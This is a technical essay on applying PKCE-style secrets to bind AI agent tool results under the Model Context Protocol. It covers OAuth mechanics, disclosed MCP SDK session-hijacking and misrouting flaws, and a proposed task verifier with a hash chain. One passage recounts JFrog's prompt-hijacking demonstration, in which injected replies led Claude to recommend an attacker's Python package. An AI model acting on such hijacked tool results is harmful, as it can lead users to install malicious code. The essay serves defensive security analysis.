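# Can PKCE-style binding tie an AI agent's tool results to the session that requested them?

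## How PKCE works and how an AI agent calls a tool

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE, pronounced "pixy") extends OAuth, a protocol that lets one application get limited access to a person's data in another without handling that person's password. OAuth sends the application a short-lived code through the user's browser or phone, where another program can sometimes intercept it. PKCE makes a stolen code useless because the server accepts the code only with a secret held by the application that requested it.

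AI agents raise a problem that looks similar. An agent is a language model running inside ordinary software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or booking a flight. Each action is a tool call that produces a result. That result should reach only the agent run that requested it, and serve only the person the agent was working for. Whether the PKCE pattern can ensure this depends on how closely a tool call resembles an OAuth exchange, and the resemblance is partial.

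### The OAuth authorization code flow

Before OAuth, a person who wanted a printing website to fetch photos from a storage website had to give the printing website their storage password. According to *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the protocol's next version, the printing website then has to store the password and gains access to far more than the photos. The owner can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other application that uses it.

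OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a limited permission. Four parties take part. The resource owner is the person with the photos, the client is the printing service, the resource server holds the photos, and the authorization server logs the owner in and issues tokens. Manning's *The OAuth dance*, a chapter of a textbook on the protocol, follows the photo printer through the exchange, which runs roughly like this:

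1. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The web address carries the request: which client is asking, what it wants, and the redirect address to which the browser should return.
2. The user logs in at the authorization server and approves. The printing service never handles the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with an authorization code attached.
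4. The printing service takes the code out of the address and sends it directly to the authorization server's token endpoint, the address at which the server exchanges codes for tokens.
5. The server checks the code and replies with an access token, which the printing service then presents whenever it fetches a photo.

The flow detours through a code because it uses two different paths. Steps 1 and 3 go through the front channel, meaning software that neither endpoint controls, here the browser. Steps 4 and 5 go through the back channel, a direct encrypted connection between client and server. The browser can read and alter whatever crosses the front channel. Manning explains that OAuth's designers allowed for this by making sure that nothing sent that way is enough on its own to obtain access. Parecki (2019), an editor of the new draft, adds that the sender cannot find out whether the data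 arrived, or whether someone stole or copied it.

An ordinary access token would be risky to send by such a path, because it is a bearer credential and works for whoever holds it. Losing the authorization code is less serious. Hardt and colleagues recommend that the code expire within ten minutes, and they require the server to exchange it only once.

In the original design, the client also had to present its own password, the client secret, along with the code in step 4. A website can keep this secret on its own machines, but everyone who downloads a phone app also downloads any secret included in it. OAuth calls programs that can't keep a secret "public clients". They sent nothing confidential with the code, so the code itself was in practice a bearer credential.

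### The attack PKCE was written for

PKCE became an internet standard in September 2015 as RFC 7636. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) starts from an attack that takes place on a single phone.

Suppose the photo printer is now a phone app. To receive the browser's response after the login, the app registers a private address prefix with the phone's operating system, say `photoprint:`. When the browser opens an address with that prefix, the operating system opens the app and passes it the address. Some operating systems let several apps register the same prefix, and a malicious app on the phone has registered this one too. After the user logs in and approves, the authorization server sends back an address containing the code, and the operating system passes it to the malicious app. The malicious app sends the code to the token endpoint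 with the printing app's client ID, which is the same in every copy of the app and so isn't secret. Because the code is valid and the ID is correct, the server returns the token to the malicious app.

Encryption on the network does not help here, because the theft happens between two programs inside the device. Sakimura and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has many preconditions, but they report that it had occurred in practice. The defences available at the time required each installed copy of an app to have its own secret or its own redirect address, and ordinary apps had neither. PKCE lets a copy of the app create a new secret for each request and discard it afterwards.

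### The verifier and the challenge

The secret is the code verifier. Sakimura and colleagues recommend that the client draw 32 random octets (bytes, or 256 bits) and write them in base64url, an encoding that uses 64 characters safe to put in a web address. Each character carries six bits, so 256 bits need 43 characters, which is also the minimum length the standard allows; the maximum is 128. From the verifier the client computes the code challenge:

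```
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(ASCII(verifier)))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function that quickly turns any input into 256 bits, and there is no practical way to recover the input from the output. The input to the hash is the 43-character string. If an implementer hashes the original 32 octets instead, the result will differ and the login will fail.

An appendix to the standard works through one case. The random octets begin 116, 24, 223 and end 132, 141, 121. Base64url turns the first three into the characters `dBjf`, and the whole verifier is:

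```
dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
```

Hashing that string gives 32 new octets, beginning 19, 211, 30. Encoded in the same way, they become the challenge:

```
E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

The exchange then follows the ordinary code flow with two additions. In step 1, the client includes the challenge and the method name, `S256`, in the authorization request. When the server issues the code, it records both with it. It can store them in its own database or encrypt them inside the code, as long as nobody else can extract the challenge from what it sends out. In step 4, the client sends the verifier with the code. The server hashes and encodes the verifier, then compares the result with the recorded challenge. If they match (in this example, both are `E9Mel…`), the server issues the token. Otherwise, it returns the error `invalid_grant`.

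PKCE does not stop the malicious app from intercepting the code, but the app has no verifier to send with it. An invented verifier will hash to a different value, and finding the right one means searching 2^256 possibilities. The standard therefore does not use a salt, the public random value commonly added to a password before hashing. A salt slows down attackers who try likely passwords from a dictionary, and there is no dictionary of 256-bit random strings.

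The challenge does not need to be confidential. The client sends it over the front channel and the code comes back the same way, but an attacker who reads both gains nothing. The client keeps only the verifier secret, until it sends the verifier over the back channel in the same message that redeems the code.

PKCE protects against an attacker who can read the app's requests only if the challenge is a hash of the verifier. The 2015 standard also permitted a method called `plain`, the default if a request named no method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. This still protects against a malicious app that receives only the server's responses, because the verifier is sent in the request. But some attackers could also read requests, which Sakimura and colleagues attribute to leaks of HTTP log information in the operating system. With `plain`, the log contained the verifier, so an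 attacker who also had the code could exchange it for a token. The `S256` method prevents this because the log contains only the verifier's hash.

PKCE included `plain` for devices that could not compute a SHA-256 hash. The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and colleagues forbids it, since any device that meets the draft's encryption requirements must already support SHA-256. According to the draft, a server that still accepts `plain` cannot tell whether a request came from a limited device or an attacker altered it to look that way.

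### What the check proves

The check shows that whoever redeems the code holds the secret behind the challenge that opened the exchange. It does not identify that party. The client's name and the user's identity come from elsewhere in the protocol.

Continuity is useful even for clients that can prove who they are. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, describes a second attack, called authorization code injection. The attacker has a victim's code for some website but cannot redeem it directly because the website has a client secret. So the attacker starts an ordinary login at that website from their own device and, when the response comes back through their browser, replaces their code with the victim's. The website then submits the stolen code with its client secret. Every identity check passes because the right client is redeeming a code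 issued to it, and the attacker's login is now attached to the victim's data.

PKCE stops this attack. The website sends the verifier it made for the attacker's login, the server compares it with the challenge from the victim's login, and the two do not match. The secret thus distinguishes two logins by the same client, which client authentication cannot do. This property matters more for agents than the phone attack does, because a single program may be conducting many conversations at once.

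The guarantee holds under three conditions. The first is that the verifier stays secret, since the security model Sakimura and colleagues describe depends on the attacker neither learning nor guessing it.

PKCE also works only if an honest party chose the challenge. An attacker who puts their own challenge into the victim's request already has the matching verifier, or can get the client to supply it, so the server's comparison will succeed. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they judge the attack complex.

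Lastly, the server has to enforce the check. The 2015 standard allowed servers to accept clients that did not use PKCE, and told clients to send the challenge to every server whether or not the server supported it. A client could therefore use PKCE correctly and receive its token, yet have no protection because the server had ignored the extra fields. A subtler failure occurs when a server enforces PKCE only if a challenge is present, so that removing the challenge turns the protection off. Lodderstedt and colleagues now require servers to refuse a verifier when the original request contained no challenge. They also require public clients to use PKCE and recommend it for all other clients.

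### One tool call from start to finish

Several programs take part in a tool call, and the word "agent" tends to obscure the distinction between them. The model is the language model, which reads and produces text. The host program is the ordinary software around it, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool, which assembles the text the model reads (its context) and acts on what the model writes. The tool server carries out the call. The principal is the person, organisation or service on whose authority the agent makes the request. A session is one continuous run of the agent for one principal. A principal may have several sessions open at once. For example, an employee might have one agent planning a trip and another summarising contracts.

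Host programs and tool servers increasingly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's section on tool calls uses a weather service as its example (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Suppose the employee planning the trip asks whether to pack a coat for New York.

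The host program has already asked the weather server for its list of tools and received a name (`get_weather`), a description, and a schema stating that the tool takes a location. The host places this information in the model's context next to the employee's question and runs the model. The model proposes calling `get_weather` with the location "New York". This has no effect outside the host program yet. According to AI Engineer's *model context protocol*, the model only proposes an operation and its arguments, and application code performs the call if it accepts the proposal. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse the call at this stage.

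If the call goes ahead, the host's MCP client, which handles exactly one server, sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name, the arguments and a message number (2 in the specification's example). The server looks up the weather and replies with the same number and a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host program matches the reply to the request, adds the text to the context of the trip-planning session and runs the model again. The model then writes that the coat isn't needed.

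The connection and the host program's bookkeeping determine where the weather report ends up. The server normally replies along the path the request took, and the host assigns the reply to the trip-planning window rather than the contracts window. The message number helps with that bookkeeping, but it is a small integer and not a secret. The server has no role in choosing the session. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and servers receive only the context they need. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol does not cover how an application uses its model or manages context.

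The server also receives little information that could identify the agent session. Under the previous version of the protocol, a server could issue a session ID that the client had to repeat in every later message. That ID identified a connection between a client and a server, which didn't have to correspond to one run of an agent. The July 2026 version removed the ID so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client software's name and version, a list of the client's capabilities and, if the server requires authorization, an access token. The server can use the token to identify the principal making the request, but it can't use any of these fields to distinguish the employee's two windows unless the host program obtains a different token for each window or adds information of its own.

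MCP already uses PKCE. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use it, with `S256` wherever they are technically capable, and to stop if the authorization server does not advertise support. This closes the enforcement gap left open in 2015. But PKCE protects the authorization code that the client exchanges for its access token, once, before any tool call. The verifier has already been used by the time the weather report comes back, and nothing in the exchange ties the report to it.

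### Results that are content and results that are handles

The weather report is content, meaning that anyone who reads the reply has the information. Tool servers can also return a handle, an identifier that someone must present to the server to obtain or act on something stored there. For example, a Model Context Protocol server can include the text of a source code file in its reply. It can also return a resource link to the same file, which gives an address, a name and a file type, and the host must then make another request to get the text.

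Servers also use handles to keep state between calls. In the specification's shopping example, the `create_basket` tool returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, and every later call that adds an item must include it. A server can likewise answer a slow request with a task handle, which the client uses to get the result later. With the session ID gone, the Model Context Protocol project recommends explicit handles for keeping state and expects the model to carry them. The server's reply puts the identifier into the context, and the model repeats it as an argument when it proposes the next call. The project considers this an advantage because the model can reason about handles and pass them from one tool to another.

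PKCE's method suits handles but not content returned directly. It works because OAuth splits delivery into two steps, and an attacker who succeeds at the first can still fail at the second. A handle also involves two steps. Someone who copies `bsk_a1b2c3` out of a transcript must still present it to the server, which can require something more before it opens the basket. Content arrives in a single step, so if a weather report or a summary of a confidential contract reaches the wrong session, the server has no later chance to require a verifier. The server could add a second step by returning a handle for everything or encrypting each result to a key that only the requesting session holds. That would change how tools work, and for a quick call it would add a round trip or a decryption step to an exchange that already runs over a direct connection.

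Handles also differ from authorization codes in how long and how often they are used. An authorization code is used once, within minutes, while a basket identifier is used repeatedly, and in the specification's sample tool description baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. A secret that the client reveals at first use would protect only that use, so a PKCE-like scheme for baskets would need a fresh proof on each call. A task handle that the host redeems once for a finished result is closer to an authorization code. MCP also gives handles no special status. A handle is an ordinary string inside a result, so a host program that wanted to attach a secret to it would first have to tell handles from other strings.

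The front channel is the hardest part of PKCE to match to an agent's tool calls. PKCE exists because the code has to pass through a browser or an operating system that neither endpoint controls. A host program calling a remote server usually has a back channel from the start, and a tool server running as a local process on the same machine may not use the network at all. Hardt and colleagues warn that encryption on a back channel sometimes ends at a load balancer instead of the server behind it, so anything at that point can read the traffic. The model's context is a more interesting candidate for the front channel, because a handle passes through it between calls and neither the host's code nor the server's determines what the model will write. Unlike an OAuth client with a browser, though, the host program controls what goes into the context.

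The table sets the parts of PKCE against their nearest counterparts in a tool call.

| PKCE element | Possible counterpart in a tool call | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Host program | Good, though one host program may run many sessions |
| Authorization server | Tool server | Good: each issues something and can check a later request for it |
| Resource owner | Principal | Fair: the owner approves each new grant, while a principal may never see an individual call |
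| Authorization request | `tools/call` message | Fair: both open the exchange, but the tool call normally uses the back channel |
| Front channel | The model's context, or an intermediary that can read traffic | **Doubtful:** the host program controls the context, and many calls have no intermediary |
| Authorization code | Handle, such as a task ID | Good for a handle redeemed once; **doubtful** for one in repeated use; no counterpart when the result is content |
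| Code verifier | A random secret that the host program makes for one call and keeps out of the context | Possible, but MCP defines no such field |
| Code challenge | The hash of that secret, sent with `tools/call` | Possible, with the same gap in MCP |
| Redemption at the token endpoint | The later request that presents the handle | Good for handles; no counterpart when the result is content |
| Access token | The result itself | **Doubtful:** a token can expire or be revoked, while content stays known to whoever has read it |

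## How tool results have reached the wrong party

A tool result reaches the wrong party when someone else takes over the connection that should carry it, or when the server picks the wrong connection. Both have happened in the official software for building MCP servers. In some published cases an attacker needed only a stolen identifier, and in one the attacker could predict the identifier. In others there was no attack, and a programming error gave one customer's data to another. A PKCE-style verifier protects against theft, so how much it would have helped depends on the cause and on whether the recipient had to request the result or the server simply sent it.

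### What a JSON-RPC request ID does

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard for asking another program to run a procedure. The message number in the weather example was a JSON-RPC request ID. Under the JSON-RPC specification, the client chooses this ID, which lets it send several requests without waiting for each answer, as Model Context Protocol's *Class JsonRpcMessageWithId* explains. If a host program asks for a weather report and a list of flights, and the flights come back first, the ID shows which request each reply answers.

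The ID does not show which client should receive the reply. Different clients often use the same IDs because MCP's client libraries count up from 0. A reply numbered 2 therefore fits any client waiting for an answer to its own request 2. An outsider can also easily guess an ID. Several of the failures below depend on IDs being either repeated or guessable.

### Stolen session IDs

The thefts involve the session IDs that MCP used until July 2026. Each ID identified an MCP session, which is a client's connection to a server rather than a run of an agent. A client could use the ID to send requests or to open a Server-Sent Events (SSE) stream, an HTTP response that the server holds open and writes messages to as they arise.

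In March 2026 GitHub disclosed a flaw in how the official Ruby SDK handled these streams. (An SDK, or software development kit, is a library on which developers build their own programs.) NVD's *CVE-2026-33946 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers all versions before 0.9.2 and gives GitHub's severity score of 8.2 out of 10. The full text of GitHub's advisory, which NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) reproduces, traces the flaw to a single short function. The SDK kept one stream for each session ID. When a client asked to open a stream, the function checked that the ID existed and then wrote the new stream over the old one. The attack runs as follows:

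1. The victim's client starts an MCP session and receives the ID `abc123`.
2. The client opens a stream with that ID, and the server stores the stream.
3. An attacker who has obtained the ID opens a stream with it too, and the server replaces the victim's stream with the attacker's.
4. The victim's client calls a tool. The server writes the result to the stored stream, and the attacker reads it.

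Every later tool response also goes to the attacker. According to the advisory, the victim receives no data and no sign of the hijacking, but in the advisory's own demonstration the victim's client prints a disconnection message. The advisory does not explain how the attacker got the ID.

The Python SDK already had a defence against this. If a stream was open for a session ID, the server refused a second one with the HTTP error 409, "Conflict". That protects a stream while it is open, but the server didn't check who was asking. It would apparently have accepted an attacker who connected while the victim had no stream open, and then refused the victim. Tying the session ID to a user would close that gap, and the MCP specification already recommended it. By the advisory's count, only two of the ten official SDKs, C# and Go, did so. Most of the others checked only that a session ID existed.

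A verifier check would have stopped the Ruby attack, which closely resembles the theft PKCE was written to prevent. The attacker gets nothing until they present the stolen ID and ask for a stream, so the server can require something else first. If the client had sent a challenge when it started the MCP session, and the server had demanded the verifier before attaching any stream, the stolen ID would have been useless by itself. But the secret would have had to cover the whole MCP session, since one stream carries the results of many calls. A single-use verifier would not have been enough, because clients also reopen streams that drop.

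The 409 refusal applied only to streams, and the Python SDK had a related flaw in how it accepted requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, reports that versions before 1.27.2 matched each request to an MCP session by its ID alone. Even when the server required an access token, it did not compare that token with the one used to start the session. A person with a valid account could therefore send requests in another customer's MCP session if they knew its ID.

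The transport, the method of carrying messages between client and server, determined where the answer went. On the older SSE transport, the server pushed it to the victim's stream. On the newer Streamable HTTP transport, the server returned it in its reply to the attacker's request, so the attacker could read it. The repaired SDK records which principal started each MCP session. Anyone else who presents that session's ID gets a 404 error, just as they would for an ID that doesn't exist.

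Ruby developers had to make a second repair because the March fix had not tied session IDs to their owners. Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv* describes the attack that remained possible. The attacker sends a tool call to an address containing the victim's session ID. The server runs the tool in the victim's MCP session and pushes the result to the victim's stream, where the victim's client accepts it as the answer to one of its own requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), the record of this flaw, is dated 29 July 2026 and lists version 0.23.0 as the fix. The harm comes from actions taken in the victim's name and from the false result the victim receives, and the severity score of 8.3 includes no loss of confidentiality.

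A separate secret for each tool call would not have prevented either of these later flaws, because the attacker makes the call and so would choose the challenge and hold the matching verifier. On Streamable HTTP, the attacker would pass the check and collect the result. On SSE, the server sends the result to the victim without any step where it could check a verifier. Both attacks would have failed if the victim's client had set a secret at the start of the MCP session and had to prove it held that secret with every message. Comparing each caller with the principal who started the session would also have blocked them, and the Python developers chose this fix.

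### A session ID that an attacker could predict

An attacker can obtain a badly generated session ID without stealing it. JFrog, a software security company, found such a case in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP support to a C++ web framework. When a client connected over SSE, the server used the memory address of its session record as the session ID. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) shows the line of code responsible.

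Memory addresses are poor session IDs because programs reuse them. When a server closes a session and frees its memory, the next session may well get the same address, and therefore the same ID. An attacker can quickly open and close many sessions, record the addresses, and wait for the server to assign one of them to a real client. The attacker needs network access to the server but doesn't need to read the victim's traffic.

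An attacker with a live session ID can send their own requests, and the server delivers the answers to the victim's stream, alongside the answers to the victim's requests. The victim's client should discard replies to requests it did not send, and most clients accept only replies with an ID they expect. But those IDs are small consecutive numbers, so the attacker can send many requests with low numbers until one matches.

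JFrog demonstrated this on a test server that recommends Python packages, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the attacker's choice instead of the real answer. A developer who installed it could have run the attacker's code. JFrog's formal notice, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw at 6.8 out of 10.

To help here, a verifier check would have had to happen when the attacker's requests arrived, before the victim retrieved the results. An attacker could predict the memory address, but not a random secret generated by the victim's client. A check at retrieval would not have helped, because the victim's client had opened the stream legitimately and would have passed any test of its right to read it.

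JFrog recommends simpler repairs. Servers should generate session IDs with a secure random generator, using at least 128 bits of randomness, and clients should replace their consecutive request IDs with unpredictable ones. The second change would use request IDs for security, a purpose JSON-RPC does not assign to them. A client that picks a long random number can reject a reply from an attacker who never saw the request, but the server would still have to determine where to send the reply.

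Better random numbers also don't prevent the theft of session IDs. The Python SDK's session IDs were already random, and OSV lists logs and network observation as ways an attacker could have obtained one.

### Replies misrouted without an attacker

Versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the official TypeScript SDK could send a result to the wrong client even when everyone involved was behaving properly. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), which carries GitHub's advisory on this flaw (CVE-2026-25536), covers two faults that arise when a developer uses one software object to serve several clients at once.

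The first fault is in the transport object, which manages the HTTP connections and keeps a table linking each request ID to the connection waiting for the answer. This works for a single client, but two clients sharing the object can use the same ID. Suppose the first client sends request 2, for a summary of a confidential contract, and the table links 2 to its connection. Before the summary is ready, the second client sends its own request 2, for a weather report, and the table now links 2 to the second client's connection. When the summary is finished, the server looks up 2 and sends the summary to the second client. That client is waiting for a reply numbered 2, so it accepts the message, and its host program puts the text into the model's context.

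The second fault arises because the server object keeps a reference to only one transport. When another client connects through its own transport, the new reference silently replaces the old one. Final answers to requests the server is already handling still reach the right client. But if the earlier client then sends a new request, the server can send the answer to the later client, while the earlier one waits until it times out.

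Messages that the server sends during a call, such as progress reports and requests for more information from the user, can also reach the wrong client. This goes unnoticed only if the request IDs happen to match. Otherwise, the software raises an error. Notifications that belong to no particular request always go to the client that connected last, so they can reach the wrong client even when no IDs match.

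Vercel's mcp-handler library inherited the problem because it relied on the TypeScript SDK and accepted the faulty versions until its own release 1.1.0. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), clients that sent requests at the same time could share authentication details as well as tool results. This is a problem for any defence that relies on identifying the caller, since a server that has mixed up two callers' credentials may approve the wrong one.

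A verifier check at retrieval could not have prevented these leaks. The second client in the example never asked for the contract summary or presented a handle for it. The server wrote the text to an open connection with no redemption step. Encrypting the summary to the first client's key would have prevented the second client from reading it.

Long random request IDs would have avoided the first fault because two clients would almost never choose the same one and overwrite each other's entry in the table. The IDs would not have needed to be secret. The developers instead made sharing an error. From version 1.26.0, the software stops with a message if a developer connects a server object that is already connected, or if a server that keeps no MCP sessions reuses a transport for a second request. The advisory recommends creating a new server object and transport for each request, or for each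 MCP session if the server keeps them. Both faults are most common on servers without sessions, according to the advisory, so removing session IDs does not remove this danger.

An older incident at OpenAI involved the same kind of mix-up, but between the company's servers and their data store. It predates MCP and involved no tool calls. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how, in 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and its servers reached Redis through a shared pool of connections. On each connection, the software matched replies to requests by their order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed on the connection and went to the next request.

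The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type happened to match, the server treated another user's data as a valid answer. OpenAI's change early on 20 March sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Besides the conversation titles, the bug may have exposed payment-related details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

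A request ID would have helped there, because the leftover reply would have carried the number of the cancelled request. A verifier held by the user's browser would have made no difference, because the mix-up occurred between OpenAI's server and its store, past the point where the server could have checked anything the browser sent. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it.

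The exposure at Asana, which makes project-management software, is harder to classify. Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that the server could have shown information from one customer's account to MCP users at other organisations. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its own code and said it was not the result of a hack. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana took the server offline and, according to a statement quoted in SANS's *NewsBites*, reset every connection, so users had to reconnect manually.

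Asana did not explain the bug in its notice and offered its post-mortem only on request. If the server sent replies to the wrong connections, a verifier would not have helped, as with the TypeScript SDK. The server may instead have fetched the wrong organisation's records and returned them to the session that made the request. That session would have held the correct verifier, so the check would have passed.

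## The case for a secret attached to each tool call

A server that returns a tool's result directly has no opportunity to ask for a verifier first. MCP's Tasks extension creates that opportunity for slow tools, because the server returns a task ID immediately and releases the result later. Tasks are therefore the most likely place for the PKCE pattern to fit, if it fits anywhere in an agent's tool calls.

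### How a slow tool call becomes a task

*SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the proposal that added tasks to MCP, describes cases from Amazon and its customers in which a host program could not sensibly wait for a tool to finish, such as an analysis of molecules that ran for several hours. Developers had been splitting such tools in two, one to start the job and one to fetch the result, and relying on the model to call the second at the right time. Some models checked once and then ended their turn with a message that they were waiting. The proposal makes the host program responsible for checking instead.

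Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *SEP-2663*, redesigned tasks as an optional extension to the July 2026 version of MCP. Suppose the employee's contracts session sends a long agreement to a summarising tool that needs twenty minutes. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The host program sends `tools/call` and declares in the same message that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides to create a task. It stores the task, then replies with a task ID, the status `working`, a lifetime and a suggested interval between checks.
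3. The host sends `tasks/get` with the task ID every few seconds. While the work continues, the server returns only the task's status.
4. If the server needs an answer from the user, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes its question in the next reply. The host sends the answer with `tasks/update`.
5. When the summary is ready, the server returns it in its reply to the next `tasks/get`, in the form that a direct call would have produced.

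The host can also send `tasks/cancel`, although the server does not have to stop. To avoid checking repeatedly, the host can send `subscriptions/listen` with a list of task IDs, which opens a long-lived stream. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, each message on that stream carries the whole task, so the server sends the finished summary to the subscriber without a further request.

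The extension's text lets a server use the task ID as a bearer token for everything it has stored about the task, with no other check. On such a server, someone with another person's ID can read the result, subscribe to it, answer the server's questions in the owner's place, or cancel the work, according to *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company Mindgard. OAuth's public clients had the same weakness before PKCE.

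Over HTTP, tasks even have something like a front channel, because the design needs software between the two endpoints to read the task ID. The host must copy the ID into a header named `Mcp-Name` so that a load balancer can pass the request to the server instance that holds the task.

### A verifier for retrieving a task

No one appears to have published a proposal to protect task retrieval the way PKCE (RFC 7636) protects authorization codes. The construction below applies PKCE to the Tasks extension and is not an existing standard.

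Two drafts from 2026 address related problems. Das (2026), in *Tool-Use Binding*, proposes that a local program block a tool call until it has verified an authority tied to that call's exact arguments. *Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance* (2026) ties a signed grant of authority to the connection on which an agent presents it. Neither draft uses a secret attached to the call to control who collects the result.

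The natural place for such a secret is `_meta`, a field in which MCP messages carry additional information. Model Context Protocol reserves some key names in that field for its own use, so an outside developer would choose a name under their own domain. With the example values from RFC 7636, the host would add this to the call:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.example/task-proof": {
    "challenge": "E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM",
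    "method": "S256"
  }
}
```

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The host program creates a verifier as in PKCE and saves it in its record of the session.
2. It sends the matching challenge with `tools/call`.
3. If the server creates a task, it stores the challenge with the task and returns the task ID as usual.
4. The host includes the verifier in the `_meta` field of every `tasks/get`.
5. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the stored challenge. If they differ, or if the request has no verifier, the server returns the error it gives for a task that does not exist.

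Using that error in step 5 prevents an attacker from learning which IDs are real. Mindgard recommends the same practice for any server that refuses access to a task.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can avoid the enforcement gap that PKCE had in 2015 because clients and servers can declare which optional extensions they support, and the host can request the server's list before its first call. The server should also reject a verifier for any task that has no stored challenge, as current OAuth guidance requires for authorization codes. Then, if an intermediary removed the challenge from the call, the host's first check would fail and reveal the tampering.

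### What an attacker would have to find

The security claim is easiest to examine as a game between the host and an attacker. Let H be SHA-256 followed by base64url encoding.

1. The host draws a verifier *v* at random from 2^256 possibilities and sends *c* = H(*v*) with its call. The server creates a task and stores *c*.
2. The attacker receives both the task ID and *c*. They can compute as many hashes and send as many requests as they can afford, but they never see a message that contains *v*.
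3. The attacker wins if the server accepts one of their requests. For that they need a string *v′* with H(*v′*) = *c*, which cryptographers call a preimage of *c*.

If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, each string the attacker tries has about one chance in 2^256 of being *v*, and about the same chance of being a different string that hashes to *c*. After *n* tries, the probability of success is at most about *n*/2^255. An attacker who computed a billion billion hashes a second for a year would make about 2^85 tries and succeed with a probability near 2^-170.

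The attacker can make these guesses on their own machines, because they can check each one against *c*. Limiting requests to the server would not slow them down, so the verifier has to be long enough to make the search impractical.

A task ID is harder to attack in one respect, since the only way to test a guess is to ask the server. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, prints the requests and replies of a demonstration server. Its task IDs, such as `2d57ea7c18c64009a4756b42c231c3cd`, have the layout of a version 4 UUID, a common format for random identifiers that fixes six of its 128 bits and leaves 122 random. An attacker who sent a billion guesses a second for a year, aiming at one live task, would have these odds:

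```
guesses in a year:      10^9 × 3.16 × 10^7  ≈  2^54.8
probability of a hit:   2^54.8 / 2^122      ≈  2^-67
```

That is about one chance in 170 billion billion. With a million live tasks on the server, the chance of hitting any of them is one in 170 trillion, and few servers could answer a billion requests a second. A verifier therefore adds no useful protection against guessing if the server generates its IDs properly.

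The extension requires task IDs to have "sufficient entropy" without giving a number. Mindgard points out that a version 1 UUID, which contains the time of its creation, could satisfy the wording. The verifier would still protect a task with such an ID, because the verifier's randomness comes from the host. But a server's developers could replace a poor ID generator more easily than they could add a new check to every request.

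The case for the verifier is that task IDs can leak. *CVE-2026-52870*, a report by the security firm SecureLayer7, describes a flaw in the official Python SDK that exposed them. Versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1 included an experimental form of tasks. On servers that had turned it on, any client could send `tasks/list` and receive the ID of every task, so long random IDs offered no protection. The client could then read other clients' results, cancel their work, and take the server's queued questions before the rightful client received them.

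A stored challenge would have blocked each of those requests, since the list gave the attacker no verifiers. This assumes the developers would have remembered to check it, and they had in fact omitted any check of who owned a task. Their fix put a marker for the MCP session in each task ID and refused requests from other sessions. The July 2026 version of MCP has no such sessions, although the new extension also removes `tasks/list`.

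In a simpler design, the server would create a second secret and return it with the task ID. The host could keep the secret out of the `Mcp-Name` header and anywhere else the ID has to appear, but anyone who could read the server's reply could retrieve the result. Under the PKCE construction, someone who reads both the call and the reply has only the ID and the challenge, which aren't enough to retrieve the result. That advantage lasts until the host first checks on the task and sends the verifier.

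### Repeated checks and the hash chain

An OAuth client sends its verifier once, in the message that uses up the code, so a copy found later in a log is useless. But a host program sends its verifier every time it checks on a task. In the extension's example, a task has a lifetime of one hour and a suggested polling interval of five seconds, which allows 720 checks. This makes the verifier a second bearer credential, because anyone who reads one of these requests has both the task ID and the verifier, and can use them until the server deletes the task.

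A hash chain avoids this by giving each check its own secret. Leslie Lamport proposed the idea for computer passwords in 1981. For three checks, the host draws one random value, *x0*, and hashes it three times:

```
x1 = H(x0)     x2 = H(x1)     x3 = H(x2)
```

It sends *x3* with the call and then reveals the other values in reverse order:

| Message | Value sent | What the server checks | Value the server then keeps |
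|---|---|---|---|
| `tools/call` | *x3* | Nothing yet | *x3* |
| First `tasks/get` | *x2* | H(*x2*) = *x3* | *x2* |
| Second `tasks/get` | *x1* | H(*x1*) = *x2* | *x1* |
| Third `tasks/get` | *x0* | H(*x0*) = *x1* | *x0* |

Suppose an attacker finds *x2* in a log after the first check. The server now expects a value that hashes to *x2*, but the attacker can only hash *x2* to get *x3*. They would have to find a preimage of *x2*, as in the original game.

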